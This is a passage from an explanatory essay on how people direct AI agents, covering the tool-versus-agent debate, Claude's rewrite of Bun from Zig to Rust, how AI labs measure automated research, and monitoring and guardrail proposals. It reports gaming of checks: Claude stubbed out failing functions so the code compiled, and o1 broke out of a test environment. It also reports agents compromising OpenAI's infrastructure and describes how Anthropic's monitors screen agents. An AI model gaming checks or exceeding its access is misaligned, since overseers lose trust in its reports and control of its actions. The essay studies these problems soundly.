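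*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a planning tool may recommend using itself to carry out the plan, because the best plan makes the best use of the controller's resources, which include the AI. A manager who asks for the best way to keep his shelves full may well be told to let the program place the orders. He can refuse, but he will have to explain to the owner why he rejected the best plan.

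*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the commercial argument to current companies, which try to make their AIs more agentic because users want it. It also questions whether developers can choose to make tools at all, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

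### The executive who adds nothing

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before the report appeared. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that people would stay in control of the services.

He imagined a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and its separate AI services may merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". A human would still have set the goal, but only once and with no end date.

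This objection fits Drexler's own account. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority unless others forced them out, perhaps after they had lost the trust of "more powerful human decision makers". Shareholders fit that description, and if they believe a machine would earn them more, they will care little about an executive's wish to keep his job. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this outcome would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

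Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. An overseer that could combine them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too. If so, they disagreed mainly about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

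Ngo doubted that it could, because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. Programs might learn to divide such work among themselves, but Ngo expected people who insisted on specifying every part, or even on understanding it, to lose to developers who let the system find its own structure. This matters for human direction because people can guide and monitor a set of services much more easily if they know what each one is for.

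### Agents with limited jobs

Drexler accepted AI agents and did not argue that AI should only give advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) said that "agents are great" and that the question was "what kind and for what scope". He was willing to call a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts, but its job is limited.

Drexler described a personal assistant that would learn what its user wanted and carry out plans within the law, after consulting a model of what other people were likely to object to. Before taking an important action with a large effect, the assistant would present options. He expected military planning systems to present options too, because commanders would not want a machine to guess their wishes. They would say how they were willing to trade the effect on the enemy against civilian deaths and international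 opinion, and ask for plans that struck different balances.

This concedes most of Branwen's argument about speed for small decisions and keeps a person to make the large ones. But somebody has to decide which actions are important, and with thousands of actions a day, that will usually be the assistant. Competitive pressure also applies to large decisions. Drexler's reply is convincing when the person knows something about his own wishes that the machine doesn't, as the commander does, but it is much weaker when he only passes on the machine's advice, as Ngo's executive does.

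Drexler also doubted that anyone would train one system to do everything. A reinforcement learner improves by earning rewards, and he asked what single reward could teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. He saw these as distinct tasks for different services.

### What changed by 2023

Research on language models answered part of that question within a few years. Training a single model to predict text taught it a good deal of both chemistry and Greek, but not how to play tennis. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report. He thought its general picture of AI development fitted the facts quite well, but admitted that the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

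Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, one general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw this as a world of services, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He accepted that the models had considerably weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build, but he didn't think they had refuted it.

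Drexler also now believed that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. A language model can predict text without having goals, but it can also imitate someone who has them, so a user may be able to turn it into an agent by asking. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than a well-organized group of limited ones.

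Some of his proposals for human direction had come true. People could state tasks in ordinary language, and the models could predict fairly well what others would approve of. He had separated guidance from participation with very fast automated research in mind, but that research had not yet happened. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models for them, so they would come to seem much like a general agent to the user.

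General models also removed a safeguard that specialized services would have provided automatically. A program that can only translate can't order paper, even if told to. A general model that translates letters for a warehouse could also place orders if someone gave it access to the ordering system, so the manager has to decide what it may do as well as what he wants done.

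## AI agents in 2025 and 2026 and the direction they still receive

Programmers have already given general models much of this kind of access. A coding agent can read a program's files, change them, run the result and use the errors to decide what to change next. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one very large job of this kind in enough detail to show who decided what.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

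Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging programs in JavaScript and TypeScript, two languages common on the Web. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such faults. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects much of the code that would misuse memory.

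But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner had ruled out translating them into Rust because he thought it would take a small team a year, with no time for other improvements. In May 2026 he tried giving the job to Anthropic's model Claude, mostly in a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Eleven days later the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests, and he merged it into the main code.

| Part of the work | Sumner | Claude |
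|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decided to move Bun to Rust to prevent memory faults | Nothing |
| Criterion | Required the same behaviour as before, using the tests Bun already had | Nothing |
| Planning | Chose to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old code | Wrote a translation guide after three hours of discussion with him |
| Execution | Started about 50 automated workflows | Wrote, reviewed and corrected the code |
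| Handling the unforeseen | Read the output and had the instructions changed when something went wrong | Fixed compiler errors and failed tests |
| Judging the outcome | Read part of the code, tried the program and decided to merge it | Reviewed each change before it went in |

Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth copy then applied the corrections. Sumner tried the loop on three files before running it on all 1,448.

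At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. Sumner supervised at most four loops and did not instruct each copy himself, so this number is not directly comparable to the much lower fan-outs that robot operators achieved. When he found a mistake, he usually changed a loop's instructions and let it redo the work. For example, about two minutes into the full run, the copies began to disrupt one another's files with version-control commands, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands.

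Sumner could not have read all the new code. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 280 hours, or 35 eight-hour days, to read at one line a second. Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Wiener had worried about machines that work faster than their operators can follow, but here the speed did little harm because the new code affected nobody until Sumner merged it. Even then, he was not yet confident enough to release it as a new version.

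### An old program as a ready-made criterion

Sumner didn't have to define a good result from scratch, because the old program already did. Suppose a warehouse's ordering program buys 400 cartons when stock falls to 149 and none when it stands at 151. A translation of that program only has to do the same, so nobody has to know why the limit is 150 or whether 150 is sensible.

A test records one case with its expected result, and a computer can check it without human judgment. On one version of Linux, Bun had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript and checked Bun's behavior, so they worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. They also gave Claude a list of things to fix. Two days after the first full run on the company's test machines, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

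These tests contain a lot of human direction, because Bun's developers had already decided case by case what the program should do. The figure of "one engineer in 11 days" does not include that work. A team building something new would have no old program to compare with and would have to make many of those decisions along the way.

A machine can satisfy a criterion it is able to check in the wrong way. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the parts compiled but did not work. Claude also began to write long comments excusing its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were running, because a skipped test can't fail.

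The translation passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One involved an "assertion", which programmers use to check that something is true while a program runs. In Zig, Bun carried out the instruction inside the assertion every time. The Rust line looks almost identical, but the version that customers use leaves out both the assertion and the instruction inside it, which broke a feature that updates Web pages during development in some projects. In another case, Claude left a temporary number in place, which reduced how many long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached.

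Strictly matching the old program would also have kept its bugs. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, partly because of Rust and partly because of the team's later work. He wanted a more stable program, and matching the old one was only a convenient test for most of the rewrite.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he was using, so his account needs independent support. Willison (2026) found that the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, as Sumner had said. This confirms that customers were using the new Bun, but not that it was better. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is still a guess, and he had a reason to be impressed. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

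### How two laboratories measure their own research

AI researchers are looking for methods that nobody has found yet, so they have no finished version to copy. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of how much of this research their models do.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

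By mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 days of agent running time for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. OpenAI sorted what agents wrote by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up only a tiny share. This is weak evidence that people still make the main decisions, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the code for it.

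The figure for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours is more useful. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of those that succeeded. OpenAI used an AI program to classify the tasks and left out those where it could not tell whether the agent had succeeded. An intervention might be anything from a one-word correction to an afternoon spent fixing the agent's work, so the figure shows that researchers often had to be available but does not measure how much of their time the agents took.

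Anthropic measured the division of work more directly, with an index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone.

| Level | What Claude does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general request | Make the request and supervise |
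| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then builds, tests and introduces the solution | Nothing |

In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, still under close human direction. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels left out where a machine's goal came from, but AL5 includes finding the problem, so moving from AL4 to AL5 would also give the machine some of the goal-setting.

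Anthropic compiled the index from messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Such records may miss what a researcher explained to a colleague in person. A percentage of "work" also depends on the unit of measurement. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks while people closely directed 74 ten-hour tasks, it would lead 26 per cent of the tasks but only about 3 per cent of the hours.

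The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. If a researcher gave an agent a general request, corrected it once and accepted the result, Anthropic could count the task as led by the model, while OpenAI would count it as requiring intervention. Both companies were also reporting on themselves.

### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to the use of AI, though that estimate was also very uncertain.

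People were still running the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found AI helped mostly as a research assistant but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

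In informal polls, staff using the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 45 + 55 ÷ 12, or about 50. The 45 days that AI doesn't shorten could include waiting for experiments to finish and for people to decide what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the slowest part of the process as Claude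 wrote more code. Sumner avoided most of this delay by relying on tests and on other copies of Claude, but this would be harder for a research result that has no tests.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's own index, because METR reached its own conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment of material they can't see.

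### Whether agents can supply the ideas

Licklider's list of human contributions included goals, hypotheses and the evaluation of results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a narrower role for people in the company's own work, where they still supply the goal but no longer the method. It also describes large remaining gaps in Claude's judgment in choosing goals.

The Decoder reports that in one of the futures Anthropic has sketched, people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic considers itself on this path. Even at the lower figure, each person would direct as much work as 100 people do now, so a badly chosen goal would waste far more work than it does today.

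An agent that chooses its own method can also miss the point of the goal. Suppose a researcher gives an agent the question behind his unpublished paper. The agent could run every experiment correctly and still produce a result that he rejects because it doesn't settle the question. The experiments may have tested something slightly different, or the conclusion may go further than the data support. A test suite will not catch these problems, because catching them takes a person, or perhaps another program, with a good understanding of why he asked the question.

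Agents might still beat people at finding ideas, because they can make many more attempts. If each method an agent tries has a 10 per cent chance of beating the best human idea, an agent that tries 20 independently has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If attempts are cheap to run and the scoring is reliable, a company has good reason to prefer 20 mostly mediocre guesses that include a winner to one thoughtful proposal. If the scoring is unreliable, more attempts also make it more likely that a bad method will score well by luck.

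Agents are likely to do better when they can tell for themselves whether an idea has worked. They can try a method on a known failure and see whether the failure becomes rarer, but with an open question they first have to decide what would count as an answer. Someone also has to decide that the failure is worth correcting or the question is worth asking.

### A goal and its limits

People who give an agent a goal usually mean to rule out some ways of reaching it. A manager who asks an agent to keep the shelves full does not expect it to log into a competitor's computer to find a cheaper supplier, and is unlikely to think of forbidding it. An agent's authorized scope is what it may do in pursuit of its task.

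In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. People still set the company's research priorities, but this did not prevent the compromise. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Shutting down a whole service is a blunt way to supervise agents, but the company could do it without first working out what each one was trying to do.

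Even rare violations add up when agents do many tasks. If an agent stays within its limits on 999 tasks out of 1,000, a user who gives it one task a day will see a violation about once every three years, while a company that gives it 30,000 tasks a day will see about 30 a day. Some would be trivial, but a deleted database or an intrusion into someone else's system may be impossible to undo.

From 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run its new model Astra in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that it might have cyber capabilities that the company's safety framework classes as critical. The restriction was based on Astra's possible capabilities and applied whatever goal anyone gave it. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent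 of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

Anthropic relies mainly on other programs for everyday supervision of its AI agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

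A slower automatic system looks at records of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review. Programs then choose about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, for a person to look into. Researchers also see the results of the agents they direct.

The psychologists of 1951 would probably have approved of an automatic monitor, because it can screen a billion decisions without lapses in attention. But its count of blocked actions leaves out any harmful actions it allowed, and the people at the end of the chain may never learn of them.

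### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural network research, and colleagues proposed not giving the most capable AI systems goals at all. They argued that staying switched on, gaining resources or deceiving the people in charge may help an agent achieve almost any long-term goal. Developers might create such goals by accident, because they train models to imitate people, who have goals, and to win people's approval, which a model can sometimes do by misleading them.

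Their alternative, which they called Scientist AI, would explain and predict what happens in the world but would not try to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. The other would answer questions by combining the theories according to how probable each one is. Suppose a warehouse manager asks whether a supplier will close within a year. One theory, with a probability of 60 per cent, is that the supplier is sound and has a 10 per cent chance of closing. The other is that it is hiding its debts and has a 50 per cent chance. The answer is:

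0.6 × 10 per cent + 0.4 × 50 per cent = 26 per cent

A system that used only the likelier theory would have estimated the risk at 10 per cent and given the manager false confidence. He still has to decide whether a 26 per cent risk is acceptable and act on his decision.

With Scientist AI, people would still set all the goals and would again decide what actions to take, as in the old division of work. But the machine would produce the hypotheses, which in 1960 were supposed to come from people. Bengio and colleagues hoped scientists could use it to speed up their research, including research on making AI safe.

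The main objection, which advocates of tool AI had faced earlier, is that people want work done and will choose a system that does it over one that gives advice. A programmer could also easily turn the predictor into an agent by writing a short program that uses it each day to find which of 1,000 possible orders is most likely to keep the shelves full, then places that order. The two programs together would pursue a goal, even though the predictor would still have none.

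Bengio and colleagues also proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that others build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a set threshold. This is better than hoping that companies will do without agents, because a company could keep most of the agents' speed. The guardrail depends on Scientist AI being accurate about unfamiliar actions and having no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues had a plan for achieving this but no full-scale system to test it on.

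The guardrail would also need human direction. Somebody has to define harm and choose the threshold, and a cautious threshold stops many harmless actions. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail stops 1 per cent of them, a person has to examine 100 actions, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each.
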